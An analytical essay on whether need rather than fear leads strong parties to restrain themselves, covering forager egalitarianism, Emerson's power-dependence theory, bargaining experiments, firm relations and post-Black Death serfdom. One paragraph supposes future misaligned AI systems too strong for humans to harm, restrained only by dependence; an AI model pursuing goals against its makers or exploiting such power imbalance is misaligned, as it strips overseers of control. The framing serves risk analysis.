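# Mutual dependence as a substitute for equal power in constraining the strong

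## Why the strong might hold back: fear and need

Powerful people often take less from weaker people than they could, and the same is true of some animals and governments. Two explanations recur in philosophy, anthropology and biology: taking too much is dangerous because the weak can hurt the strong, or it leaves the strong worse off because they need something the weak supply. In many relationships both are probably true, so they are easy to confuse. They can be told apart when the weak lose the power to hurt anyone, because then only the need remains.

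The Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon, who live by foraging and small-scale farming, elect leaders who are physically strong and have more kin and exchange partners, according to *Leadership in an Egalitarian Society*. Yet the psychologist Joey Cheng (2020) notes in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* that these leaders do not claim a larger share of the spoils. Why would a leader who could beat any single follower in a fight not take more?

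A leader shows restraint when he takes less from the weak than his strength alone would allow. His restraint may last out of fear, because his followers could punish or remove him, or out of need, because he would otherwise lose something they supply.

His followers may help him clear a field, take his side in a quarrel, or feed him in a week when he catches nothing. His dependence on them is how much he would lose if they stopped and he had to turn to his next-best source. They can make him feel that loss by withholding, or refusing to supply what he needs, such as by staying at home on the day he wants the field cleared. They can also use exit, leaving him for another leader, another village or a life on their own. Neither move hurts him much if he has a good substitute, meaning another source of what they supply. If a second group of families would happily clear the field, the first group's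 refusal is only a nuisance. The followers usually depend on him as well, and the sum of the two parties' dependence on each other is their mutual dependence.

Need protects followers only where the leader cannot take what he wants by force. He can seize a fish that someone has caught, but it is much harder to force a neighbor to be loyal in a fight. In *Dominance in Humans*, a review of research on coercion and rank, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich use "leverage" for the power subordinates have when they can leave or when they provide benefits that nobody can compel, such as cooperation in hunting or a warning that a predator is near. They treat coalitions, in which subordinates coordinate their aggression, as a separate influence on how far a dominant individual can go, which is nearly the same distinction as that between need and fear.

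Cheng leans towards need as the reason Tsimane' leaders hold back. Where food supplies are unpredictable, a strong custom of equal shares insures a man who has plenty this month against hunger the next. Cheng offers this as one possible explanation, and the facts of the case alone don't rule out fear. A leader may also be fond of his neighbors, or think it wrong to rob them. Such motives are sometimes strong, but followers can't use them to restrain a leader who lacks them.

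### Hobbes and Hume on the power to resist

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of the fear view in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people are by nature nearly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Some people may be bigger or cleverer than others, but in his view no such advantage is large enough to make anyone safe. This is rough equality, a balance of power in which each party can seriously harm the other, alone or with allies.

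Rough equality gives even the strongest person a reason to want a settlement, because he too may die without one. But it does not produce restraint by itself, as Hobbes recognized. People who can all kill one another have a reason to strike first, so Hobbes expected war among them until they set up a ruler strong enough to frighten everybody.

A century later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), asked what would be left without that equality. His larger thesis is that justice, by which he chiefly means the rules of property, exists only because it is useful. He tests this by imagining different circumstances. Nobody would bother to mark things as mine and yours if nature gave everyone more than they could want, and nobody would blame desperate shipwreck survivors for grabbing whatever might save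 them. The rules are no longer useful in either situation, so he thinks people are no longer obliged to keep them.

Hume then imagines a species living among humans that is rational but so inferior in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He says humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but we would not owe them justice, and they could own nothing that a human wanted. His reason is that no inconvenience would ever follow from using such secure power, so the rules of justice would be useless. But the rules would be very useful to the creatures, so the argument works only if what counts is usefulness to the party that would have to hold back.

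Hume is writing about what people owe, but in the next paragraph he turns to what they do. Europeans, he writes, thought themselves so superior to American Indians that they were tempted to "throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". So they also abandoned the gentle treatment that was supposed to remain even where justice did not apply.

Whether Hume's argument would hold if humans needed the creatures depends on what humans needed from them. If the creatures lived on good farmland, humans would take it, and needing it would only make them take it sooner. But suppose the creatures could recognize, by some sense humans lack, which plants cure a fever, and no human could tell an honest answer from a false one. The creatures would be as weak as before, but the premise that mistreating them never causes humans any inconvenience would be false. By Hume's own reasoning, some rules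 for dealing with them would then become useful.

Hume's argument depends on the creatures being unable to make the strong worse off in any way, and physical weakness is only one possible reason for that. He also makes them inferior in mind and "incapable of all resistance", which seems to rule out refusal as well as revolt. The creatures therefore lack leverage as well as force, so the thought experiment doesn't particularly support the idea that only force can make the strong hold back.

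Other passages in the same section point towards need as a reason for restraint. Hume observes that men, when united, are strong enough in every country to deny women property, and that in many nations they do. Yet he says women commonly win a share in the rights of society, which he credits, in dated terms, to their charm and address. On his account, a group that would lose any fight gains rights because members of the stronger group want its goodwill and stop acting together. He also imagines a being that needs nobody, either to survive or to reproduce, and concludes that it would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. He describes the boundaries of justice widening as separate societies begin to deal with one another for mutual advantage. On this evidence, Hume thought the strong hold back only when the weaker party has some capacity to resist and they also have some use for it.

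### How foragers control would-be rulers

The best evidence for the fear view comes from foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) searched much of the world's ethnographic writing for cases in which ordinary members of small societies tried to stop someone from dominating them. He found that nomadic foragers live as political equals, at least among heads of households, though men often dominate their wives within the family. In his account, this equality exists even though some individuals always want to dominate, because "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong".

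The mildest method is ridicule. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, a hunter who has killed a large animal must come home and say that he saw nothing, or maybe something tiny. The people who go to carry the meat complain loudly that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. One !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that they do this because a young man who kills much meat starts to think of himself as a chief, and one day his pride will make him kill somebody. When a man among the Hadza of Tanzania wanted others to work for him, they let him see how funny they found it.

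If ridicule fails, people can ignore the offender. Boehm retells the story of Inuttiaq, whom the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with in a tiny Inuit band in northern Canada in the 1960s. His neighbors took care not to cross him, because they believed that a man who never lost his temper might kill if he did. When he became the band's religious leader, he began ordering the congregation to stand at certain points in the service. At first people stood, but then more and more of them stayed seated, and he gave up. Each of them feared him, but that didn't stop them once they acted together.

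Bands could also desert a leader or replace him. Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his campaigns became nearly suicidal, and Batek foragers in Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. The Assiniboin of North America could overthrow a chief for stinginess, and their chief tended to be the poorest man in camp.

The last resort is killing, which is risky because whoever speaks up first may be killed for it and the offender's relatives may want revenge. Some groups avoid revenge by having one of the offender's own relatives do the killing. The first risk is smaller where everyone hunts. Boehm cites the anthropologist James Woodburn's observation that a Hadza man can shoot someone he fears from ambush, or while the other man sleeps, at little risk to himself. Hobbes had almost exactly this kind of secret plot in mind. Zeng and colleagues add that language lets people agree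 on a plan beforehand, and that projectile weapons and poison make size and strength matter less than in a brawl.

In *The moral consequences of social selection*, Boehm (2014) counted reports of killings by the group in 50 foraging societies and found them for 24. The societies were chosen because they resemble those that probably prevailed in the late Pleistocene, before farming. The table sorts the reports by the offense that provoked the killing.

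| Offense | Reports |
|---|---|
| Intimidating the group by malicious sorcery | 11 |
| Intimidating the group by repeated murder | 5 |
| Acting as a tyrant in some other way | 3 |
| Psychotic aggression | 2 |
| Incest, adultery or premarital sex | 6 |
| Breaking a taboo and so endangering the group | 5 |
| Theft, or cheating when sharing meat | 2 |
| Betraying the group, or another grave offense | 4 |
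| Not specified | 7 |
| Total | 45 |

The first four rows make up what Boehm calls intimidation, which is by far the most common reason for killing, with 21 reports. He concludes that nearly half of the societies reported killing an intimidator. That is too strong, because the figure of 24 societies covers killings for every reason. Eleven societies reported killing a sorcerer, and some societies appear in more than one row, so the number that killed an intimidator must be at least 11 and fewer than 21.

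The sorcery cases are also hard to interpret. Killing a man who uses claimed magical powers to terrorize his neighbors does curb a dominator, but people also accuse the unlucky and the unpopular of sorcery. Boehm, Barclay and colleagues (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, set aside the sorcerer killings of the Gebusi of New Guinea for a similar reason: the anthropologist who studied them doubted that the killers were consciously singling out aggressive people. Without the sorcery cases, ten reports of intimidation remain, and only three of those concern a tyrant as such.

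However, the true number of killings is surely higher than the number recorded. The ethnographies cover little more than a century, and most anthropologists stayed only a year or two and had come to study something else. Boehm predicts that ten thousand years of records would show bullies killed in every society of mobile foragers. He may well be right, but this is a guess. His 1999 book is not a reliable source of rates either. Boehm says he used any informative account, without systematic sampling, and found only a few political crises described in detail in several hundred ethnographies of foragers. The evidence shows that foragers on several continents sometimes kill men who try to rule them, but not how often fear of being killed restrains strong men.

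Fear may also explain less of this restraint than it first appears to. Much of what Boehm describes involves no violence. A band can desert its leader, and a congregation can refuse to obey by staying seated. Boehm explains the weakness of forager leaders partly in this way. A leader does not control the local food and water, and he usually cannot force anyone to keep him, which makes him "disposable, desertable". Expulsion also works through need. In the Arctic, living alone meant almost certain death, so even a hunter who could beat every man in his band needed the band to survive.

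Need also helps explain why the weak band together. Boehm (2000), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, suggests that early hunters had a practical reason to outlaw bullies, because they killed large game irregularly and families relied on equal shares to get by between kills. A man who took most of the meat would have ruined this arrangement for everyone.

A defender of the fear view could reasonably reply that mockery and cold shoulders may only work because everyone knows violence can follow. A bully who ignores ridicule and desertion can still be killed in his sleep. Boehm's conclusion that the weak jointly rule the strong holds up fairly well, but the forager record cannot show whether they rule by fear or by need, because the same bands had poisoned arrows, neighbors to join and meat to share.

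### Cases that would separate fear from need

Testing whether need alone can restrain the strong requires a case where the strong party needs the weak but has nothing to fear from them. A hypothetical example is a lord in an unassailable fortress who owns a silver mine, where only his miners know how to follow the seam. If only fear restrains the strong, he will leave the miners just enough to keep them alive and working. If need can restrain him too, he will treat them better than that, provided that willing miners find more silver than frightened ones and he cannot hire others.

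The opposite case is a strong party that needs nothing from the weak but can be hurt by them, such as a well-supplied raiding party camped beside a village of good archers. Fear would make the raiders careful about what they take, but need would give them no reason to hold back.

The two strong parties also want different things to happen to the weak. The lord would be poorer without the miners, but the raiders would have less to fear without the villagers. A party that holds back only from fear therefore has a lasting reason to disarm the weak, scatter them, or get rid of them. Cheng describes milder versions of this in human groups, where dominant individuals set their allies on dissenters, restrict the flow of information and undermine cohesion among those below them. A party that holds back from need wants the weak to stay alive and productive. This gives the weak some protection, but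 the strong can still treat them very badly, and the protection lasts only until the strong find a substitute.

Pure cases are rare, so changes over time are likely to be more informative. One can look for people who lost their weapons while the strong still wanted their work, or who kept their weapons after the strong had found other workers. Settings with little violence are also useful. Cheng reports a study of student project teams in which domineering members had substantial influence over decisions at first but had lost most or all of it by the fourth week, although their teammates still saw them as dominant. Members respected for their skill gained influence over the four months of the study. Presumably nobody on those teams feared a physical attack, which suggests that groups can limit a domineering member's influence without the threat of force. This is weak evidence about the powerful,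 however, because a domineering student has no armed force and the university's rules protect the other students.

The difference between fear and need matters for artificial intelligence because future AI systems may become much stronger than the people who build them. Some may be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers and users do not want. If humans could not hurt such a system, need would be the only one of the two restraints left, and it would hold only while the system depended on humans for something it could not take by force.

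## The view that being needed restrains the strong

How much need restrains a powerful party depends mostly on what alternatives that party has. The American sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He thought power belongs to a relationship between people rather than to one person. The same man may dominate one neighbor and obey another, so calling him powerful means little unless we say over whom.

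### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. A may have this power and never use it. He then proposes that it equals B's dependence on A, and that the same holds in the other direction:

Pab = Dba
Pba = Dab

Here Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B values what A supplies and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, a worker with a job offer in the next street depends less on his employer than one whose only offer is a day's travel away.

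Suppose that a follower's work is worth 100 to a chief, and that the next-best worker would bring him 60 after subtracting what it takes to feed that worker. Losing the follower would leave the chief 40 worse off, so he will give as much as 40 to keep him. If the next-best worker would bring only 10, the chief will give as much as 90, more than twice as much for the same work.

The limit is the most the chief would give, and he would rather give less. The follower's share depends partly on his own alternatives. If another chief would give him 15, he will leave if he gets less than that, so he and his current chief will settle somewhere between 15 and 40, or between 15 and 90 if the replacement is poor. A follower who has nowhere to go, or who doesn't know how hard he would be to replace, may get very little even when the limit is 90.

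### Four ways an unequal relation changes

Emerson thought that unequal relations are unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party then looks for relief. The relation can become more equal if the weaker party wants less of what the stronger one provides or finds other sources of it, or if the stronger party comes to want more of what the weaker one provides or loses its other sources.

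Emerson illustrates this with two children who have only each other to play with. They take turns, and neither gets his way all the time. Then a third child moves into the neighborhood and makes friends with one of them. The child with two playmates now has less to lose from a quarrel, so Emerson expects him to start dominating his old friend, even if neither of them understands why.

The neglected child may lose interest in playing. Emerson calls this "withdrawal" and expects it mainly when the other changes are blocked. Withdrawal frees the child from his friend's demands, but only because he has given up something he used to enjoy.

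He could also find other playmates. Something similar happens in business when two suppliers merge and their shared customers have fewer suppliers to choose from. *Resource Dependence Dynamics*, a study of advertising agencies, predicted that clients shared by two merging agencies would withdraw, depending on their alternatives, and found that such mergers did provoke reactions.

In Emerson's third change, the weak give status to the powerful. A group's most valued members are often the ones who need it least, because other groups would gladly take them. The group gives up little by granting a valued member prestige, but he loses it if he leaves, so he becomes more dependent on the group. In one of Emerson's experiments, highly valued members conformed strongly to the group only if other groups valued them too. He took this as support for the idea that groups use special rewards to keep people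 who could easily leave.

The fourth is joining forces. Suppose the worker who would bring the chief 60 is the follower's neighbor. If the neighbor agrees not to take the job, and the best remaining worker would bring only 10, the most the chief would give to keep the follower rises from 40 to 90, even though nobody has threatened to hurt the chief. Emerson saw Marx's call to the workers of the world and the labor movement generally as examples of this process.

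Experiments give some support to the idea that the weak combine against the strong. Emerson reports that they did so in his experiments, though he gives the result in one line without figures. In a psychology laboratory and on two online platforms, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues replicated the related finding that the bargainers with the most resources often end up outside the winning coalition. One reason was that strong bargainers claimed a larger share of the payoff, which made them less attractive as partners. But a coalition can also be unequal, and in Emerson's experiments the member who depended on it least received the largest rewards within it.

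Emerson also used coalitions to explain legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that someone has the right to rule, so that they obey without being forced. A university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the demand. If the dean threatened the professor for refusing to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. On this account, a ruler's authority is limited because it comes from other people's support, which they give only for certain purposes.

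The theory is weaker on how often Emerson's four changes happen. Emerson describes another response to inequality, in which weaker people change their values until obeying hurts less. He suggests that this may be how members of low castes come to accept their loss of freedom. The relation remains just as unequal, and the stronger party has even less reason to hold back. An unequal relation can therefore last a long time, and the four changes are better read as options for the weak than as predictions of what they will achieve.

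### Leverage and force

Emerson's idea of dependence is so broad that it blurs the difference between need and fear. It covers anything one party wants and another can grant or deny, which presumably includes being left unharmed. He says it covers most, if not all, of the kinds of power listed by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, and their list includes coercion. A man with a knife at his throat would then "depend" on the robber for his life. This may be a reasonable way to define power, but it doesn't help show whether a strong party holds back out of need or out of fear.

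In *Beyond Dominance* (2002), the primatologist Rebecca Lewis, unlike Emerson, divides power into dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, and leverage, which rests on things that cannot be taken by force, such as support against a rival. An animal can therefore have some power over another even if it loses every fight between them.

Lewis's distinction implies that the chief will give up to 40, or up to 90, only if he cannot get the work for nothing by threatening to beat the follower. Much human work can be extracted by such threats, as the history of forced labor shows. When it can't be, usually because the work requires goodwill, judgment or honesty that an overseer can't check, the follower's value to the chief gives the follower power.

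### Mutual dependence and power imbalance

Two relations can be equally balanced in power but differ in how much the parties depend on each other. Emerson compares Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, who committed a notorious murder together in 1924, with two casual friends. Neither pair need have a dominant partner, but Leopold and Loeb each had a great deal of control over the other, while the casual friends could drift apart without much regret. Emerson calls the average of the two parties' dependence "cohesion", which rises and falls with mutual dependence. He calls the difference between their levels of dependence "power advantage", which is the power imbalance.

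In *Power Processes in Bargaining*, the sociologist Edward Lawler (1992) based a theory of conflict on the distinction between the total power two sides have over each other and the balance between them. He points out that both sides can gain or lose power at once, though people often assume that one side can gain only what the other loses. If two countries each become the only supplier of something the other values, each gains power over the other, and the balance between them may not change. If two close friends each find a new circle of friends, each loses power over the other.

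Another of Lawler's examples seems to be mistaken. He suggests that a union and an employer both gain power over each other when the union builds up a strike fund and the employer builds up a stock of goods to sell during a stoppage. By Emerson's equations, both lose power over each other, because the strike fund makes the workers less dependent on their wages and the stock makes the employer less dependent on their work. Since their mutual dependence has fallen, a settlement should be harder to reach on Lawler's own theory.

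Lawler predicts that two parties with equal power are more conciliatory and less hostile when their total power is higher. He also predicts that parties with unequal power, if each has a significant amount, are more hostile and less conciliatory than equals. He applies both predictions to the power to withhold benefits and the power to punish, which makes his work useful for comparing need with fear.

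### What the bargaining experiments found

The evidence comes from a series of laboratory experiments by Lawler, Samuel Bacharach and other colleagues. Two people, each representing an imaginary group, exchanged offers over several rounds on a disputed issue. Neither knew what a settlement was worth to the other, and the experimenters told both to get as much as they could for their own group. The experimenters varied dependence by changing how good a deal each could expect from another bargaining partner.

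Bargainers who had only poor alternatives made larger concessions on average, and they usually reached agreement. Lawler gives agreement rates of 75% and 63% as examples, compared with 13% and 19% when both sides had good alternatives. Part of this difference can easily be explained without any change in how people treated each other, because somebody with a good offer elsewhere has little reason to settle, and walking away from a poor deal isn't hostile. The larger concessions are better evidence that dependence makes people give way.

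The other part of dependence, how much a party values what is at stake, did not have the effect Emerson's theory predicts. In some of the early experiments, the researchers also varied how much money the bargainers could win. Lawler says in a note that when people valued the possible outcomes highly, they tried harder to overcome the power this gave their opponents, for instance by conceding less. So although bargainers without alternatives conceded more, those with more to gain often conceded less. This is a problem for the view that need restrains the strong, because a strong party that badly wants what the weak supply may bargain harder.

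In the earliest experiments, pairs with equal power agreed more often than pairs with unequal power. In later experiments, which also gave people the power to punish, this advantage appeared only when the two were equal in both kinds of power and their mutual dependence was high. Equality therefore still mattered when people depended heavily on each other.

To study the power to punish, the experimenters varied how much of the other side's resources each person could destroy, for example 10% or 90%. In two studies, people inflicted damage less often when the total capacity for damage was higher. In one of them, this seemed to happen mainly in the later stages, after people had felt the effects of punishment. When the capacity was unequal, both sides inflicted damage more often, and the weaker side did so about as often as the stronger. Lawler's explanation is that the stronger party fears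 retaliation less, while the weaker one expects an attack and wants to show that it will resist.

These findings support the fear view as much as the need view, since people who could do each other serious harm mostly refrained. But they do not extend easily to violence. Lawler warns against applying the theory to arms races, because it assumes punishments mild enough for people to use repeatedly. The findings also conflict with an earlier experiment, the trucking game of Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss, in which players who could block each other did so and then retaliated. Lawler thinks the later evidence favors deterrence, but he accepts that such spirals of retaliation are plausible.

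The sociologist Linda Molm spent about a decade comparing the power to reward with the power to punish, and described the results in *Coercive Power in Social Exchange* (1997). The people in her experiments could add to a partner's earnings or take some away, and they had no binding agreements. They seldom used their power to punish. A person who depended heavily on a partner had more reason to use punishment to get better treatment, but also more to lose if the partner responded by giving less. Molm concluded that dependence both encourages and discourages coercion, which fits Lawler's result about high stakes and suggests that need does more than restrain people.

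### Companies that need each other

Relationships between companies test this view with real money and over much longer periods. For decades, researchers have studied how firms try to control the suppliers and customers they depend on, for instance by buying them. The results were mixed. *Resource Dependence Theory*, a meta-analysis of this research, notes that some studies found no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one, and mentions the criticism that researchers had conflated power imbalance with mutual dependence.

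Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) made that criticism in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*. They treated mutual dependence and power imbalance separately in a study of mergers and acquisitions among American public companies between 1985 and 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, and power imbalance made them less likely. A study that added the two together could easily have found no effect, because they would have partly cancelled out.

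The likely reason is that a weaker firm would often like to merge with a stronger one it depends on, but the stronger firm benefits from the existing terms and doesn't want to give them up. Mutual dependence helps the weaker firm overcome that resistance. This fits Lawler's predictions fairly well, as firms that need each other reach agreement and inequality makes agreement harder. But a merger is an odd kind of restraint, because it ends the dependence by putting both firms under one owner. A supplier owned by its customer can no longer refuse to sell to it.

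Gulati and Sytch's (2007) study of two American carmakers bears more directly on how the strong treat the weak. The carmakers had a reputation for hard dealing. They kept many suppliers so they could play them off against one another for lower prices, and by one account they even audited weaker suppliers to make sure their profits weren't excessive. Gulati and Sytch used fieldwork and a survey to examine how well the relationships worked for the carmakers. They expected a carmaker to do better when its supplier was the more dependent of the two.

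They found the reverse. Carmakers performed worse when they had the advantage over a supplier, and an advantage for the supplier made no difference to the carmaker's performance. Carmakers performed better when the two firms depended more on each other, partly because the firms worked together more closely and exchanged better information. A carmaker would struggle to get these benefits by threats. A supplier under pressure can be made to cut its price, but it has little reason to volunteer that a part is badly designed.

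Piskorski and Casciaro reached a similar conclusion from profit rates in American industries between 1977 and 1992. In their theory, the stronger party takes a larger share of what an exchange produces, but imbalance also raises problems of fairness, so the two sides deal with each other less often. The loss from these missed exchanges grows as mutual dependence rises. Past a certain point, the total shrinks so much that the stronger party would be better off as an equal, even with a smaller share.

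If this is right, a strong firm that needs its partners often has good reason to hold back, but that doesn't mean it will. An advantage that a carmaker never used would presumably do it little harm, so the poor results suggest that carmakers used theirs, or that suppliers expected them to. A firm also sees the saving from a lower price at once, but it may never learn what a resentful supplier kept to itself. All of these companies operated under contracts and courts, so they show how needing others affects the strong when they cannot simply seize what they want, which is the situation Lewis's concept of leverage describes.

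### What a substitute changes

When a strong party finds a substitute for what the weak supply, mutual dependence falls and the relation usually becomes less equal. Suppose a chief and his follower would each lose 90 without the other. Each may or may not then find a substitute that reduces his own loss to 40.

| Who finds a substitute | Chief's dependence | Follower's dependence | Mutual dependence | Power imbalance |
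|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 180 | None |
| The chief | 40 | 90 | 130 | 50 in the chief's favor |
| The follower | 90 | 40 | 130 | 50 in the follower's favor |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 80 | None |

If the chief finds a substitute and the follower does not, both of the conditions that Lawler links with conciliation get worse. The substitute doesn't have to be as good as the follower or actually replace him. Once the chief knows that someone else would bring him 60 instead of 10, the most he will give the follower falls from 90 to 40.

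A high total is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it can rise when only one party becomes more dependent. Suppose neither man has a substitute for the other, and each one's dependence is 90. A drought then makes the follower more desperate for the chief's stored grain, which raises his dependence to 140 and mutual dependence from 180 to 230. The chief needs him no more than before, but the follower is now less able to refuse a bad offer. Lawler's prediction about high totals applies to parties with equal power, which these two no longer have.

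So high mutual dependence helps the weak, but it does not cancel the effect of inequality. The most a chief will give depends only on how much he needs the follower, and only the follower's alternatives stop the chief from offering far less. A follower who wants lasting protection has to stay hard to replace and keep somewhere else to go. He has more control over keeping somewhere else to go, because he cannot stop other people from learning his skills.

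## The view that need leads the strong to coerce

If a chief can chain up his followers, the more he needs them, the more reason he has to do it. On this view, being needed is dangerous because it makes a person worth capturing.

Many historical cases support this view. Slaveholders and feudal lords depended on other people's work, and many of them responded by making it illegal for the workers to leave. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) note in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that most labor arrangements in human history have relied on force or the threat of it. Europeans introduced slavery on Caribbean islands whose populations had collapsed, where willing workers were presumably hardest to find.

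### Why scarce labor can lead to serfdom

The economist Evsey Domar explained how this can happen in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), published in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. Suppose good land is free to anyone who will farm it, and a farm costs little to start. A peasant can then work for himself and keep everything he grows. A landowner who wants to hire him must offer at least as much, which leaves the landowner nothing to live on. The result is a country of family farms, like the American North before it industrialized.

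A government that wants a class of landowners who do not work can start by giving all the land to that class. But as long as peasants are free to move, landowners with empty fields will outbid one another for them until wages take up nearly the whole harvest. So the government also has to stop peasants from moving. A landowner then has no rival offers to match and can take everything above what keeps the peasant alive. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all coexist, though any two can.

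He took the idea from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of Russia. From the late fifteenth century Moscow was often at war and could not pay for its army out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers estates and expected peasants to work them. Then the conquest of the Volga region, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and peasants left central Russia in large numbers. The soldiers could not match the magnates' offers to the peasants who remained, so they pressed the government to stop peasants from leaving. Russian peasants had been free before 1550, but a century later they were serfs, who could not legally leave an estate and had to work for its lord.

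Domar accepted that free people may work better, which would give lords a reason to free their serfs, but he pointed out that an owner will free a slave only if the extra output is worth more than the extra cost, which is the difference between a free worker's wage and a slave's keep. A shortage of workers increases that difference by raising wages. If the population instead grows until wages barely cover subsistence, owning people becomes pointless, and slaves "become free provided they stay poor". This is a problem for Emerson's idea that being needed gives people power, because landowners free the workers they could most easily replace.

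Domar admitted a large gap in his hypothesis. He did not explain why governments bind peasants, and where they don't, free land produces free farmers. A fall in population makes serfdom more attractive to lords, but it also makes peasants richer if they stay free, so the hypothesis cannot predict whether the result will be serfdom or freedom.

### When scarcity increases coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model in which these two effects compete. An employer has already found a worker, and he decides how much to spend on what they call guns, meaning anything that makes it worse for her to refuse him. Guards count as guns, and so do friendly courts or taking away her identity papers. He also offers her terms, with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If she runs away, she gets

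ū − g

where ū is what she could get elsewhere, her outside option, and g is the harm his guns do to her as she leaves. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Harder work costs her more but makes success more likely, and the employer has to use rewards and punishments to get it.

The employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds, and each extra unit of guns, g, lowers the wage he must pay by one unit. So guns save him most when the worker tries hard and succeeds often. An extra unit of g saves him 0.9 on average when the chance of success is 90%, but only 0.3 when it is 30%. An employer who wants more effort will therefore also use more coercion.

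A worker therefore suffers more coercion when her output is worth more, and she would be better off with a less productive employer. A better outside option reduces coercion. It makes effort more expensive to obtain, so the employer settles for less of it and has less use for guns. Since the worker's payoff is ū − g, she gains from both the higher ū and the lower g.

A shortage of workers reduces output, which raises its price and makes each success worth more to the employer. This encourages coercion. But the shortage also raises wages in places beyond the employers' control, such as towns, which discourages it. The net effect depends on whether the shortage widens or narrows the gap between what a success is worth to the employer and what the worker could get elsewhere. Suppose a successful harvest is worth 100 to a lord and a serf could earn 40 in town. If a plague raises these figures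 to 130 and 50, the gap grows from 60 to 80 and the lord coerces more. If the harvest is worth 130 but the town wage rises to 80, the gap shrinks to 50 and he coerces less.

The model assumes that the law permits coercion and that employers do not compete to attract workers. In one variation, employers must buy guns before they know whether they will find any workers to coerce. A scarcity of workers then gives them another reason to coerce less, because the guns may go unused.

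### Eastern and western Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death, which spread across Europe from the late 1340s, is the best-known test of these ideas. It made labor scarce in both western and eastern Europe, but over the next few centuries serfdom declined in the west and became stricter in much of the east.

Lords seem to have wanted to bind their workers almost everywhere. In 1444 an official in Prussia reported that the local knights wanted a law under which no peasant could leave without a letter from his lord, and no other lord could take him in without one. Western rulers also tried to control labor. England's Statute of Laborers of 1351 limited peasants' movement, and *After the Black Death* (Cohn 2007) describes new wage and price laws across much of western Europe that followed no obvious pattern. The main question is therefore why such efforts succeeded in the east and failed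 in the west.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western peasants could flee to more and stronger towns, while western demand for eastern grain made forced labor in the east more valuable. Their argument about towns is more convincing than the one about grain. Peters (2023), in *Government finance and imposition of serfdom after the Black Death*, objects that the grain trade was older than serfdom in many areas, and that in others lords sold mostly to local markets. An earlier draft of her article reports that rye at Königsberg, on the Baltic, cost about half as much in 1508 as in 1399. Domar's version does not need grain prices to rise, because high wages alone give lords a reason to bind peasants. But he conceded that his hypothesis was "of little value" for explaining the west, and he guessed that English landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants would have wanted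 peasants free to move.

Scarcity alone cannot explain coercion, because labor was already scarce in eastern Europe before the plague, and lords there had attracted settlers from the west by letting them sell their property and move freely. The historian Robert Brenner argued that the outcome depended on how well peasants could organize against their lords. Peters replies that villages in Russia and Bohemia were fairly well organized, but that lords won over the village leaders with privileges.

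Peters thinks the main difference lay with the rulers. Lords could not bind peasants by agreement among themselves, because each could gain by luring away another's workers. They needed a ruler to enforce the rules. Rulers had good reasons to refuse, because serfdom strengthened the nobles and held back growth. Peters cites Markevich and Zhuravskaya's estimate that abolishing it raised farm productivity in Russia by 16.5%. She thinks rulers gave way when they had nobody else to pay for their wars. In 1496 the Polish king needed an army of at least 40,000 to deter the Ottomans and could not afford one. The nobles supplied it in return for a statute that began to enserf the peasants. English kings could instead draw on wool duties and loans from Italian banks, and in 1427 one of them stopped the prosecution of employers who broke the Statute of Laborers, over the nobles' objections.

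Peters finds the same pattern in data from the fourteenth to the eighteenth centuries, with serfdom more likely where rulers had few other sources of money. If she is right, need had opposite effects in Poland. The king made concessions to the nobles because he needed them, while the nobles' need for the peasants led them to bind the peasants to the land. This was probably because the nobles could force the peasants to work, but the king could not force the nobles to fight.

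Her argument assumes that the plague was about equally severe everywhere, which is uncertain. Her draft lists hardly any death rates from the east, and *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)* describes the population crash as worse in the more urban parts of western Europe.

### Tests within Bohemia and Estonia

Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, studied the effect of labor scarcity on coercion by comparing 5,199 villages in Bohemia in 1757. The villages were all under the same laws, whereas countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can hardly isolate the effect of scarcity. Where there was more land per household, and labor was therefore scarcer, villagers owed their lords more forced work. An extra 10% of land per household went with up to about 4% more forced human labor, or about 10% more including work by draft animals. The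 effect faded as land became more plentiful, and for human labor it disappeared in the 5% of villages with the most land per household. One explanation they offer is that serfs with more land of their own had more reason to shirk, which made them more expensive to supervise.

Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied Estonian manors after three plagues, the last of which killed more than half the population in 1710–12. Deaths varied widely between manors, and local conditions did not predict the differences. After each plague, the manors that had lost more people demanded more work for the land their serfs farmed. After the last one, a manor with losses one standard deviation above average demanded about two more days of work a week per haken, compared with an average of about 27 days. A haken was a unit of roughly six hectares, farmed by two to four households. An estimate based on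 recorded deaths puts the increase at about five days. The effects of the two earlier plagues were much smaller.

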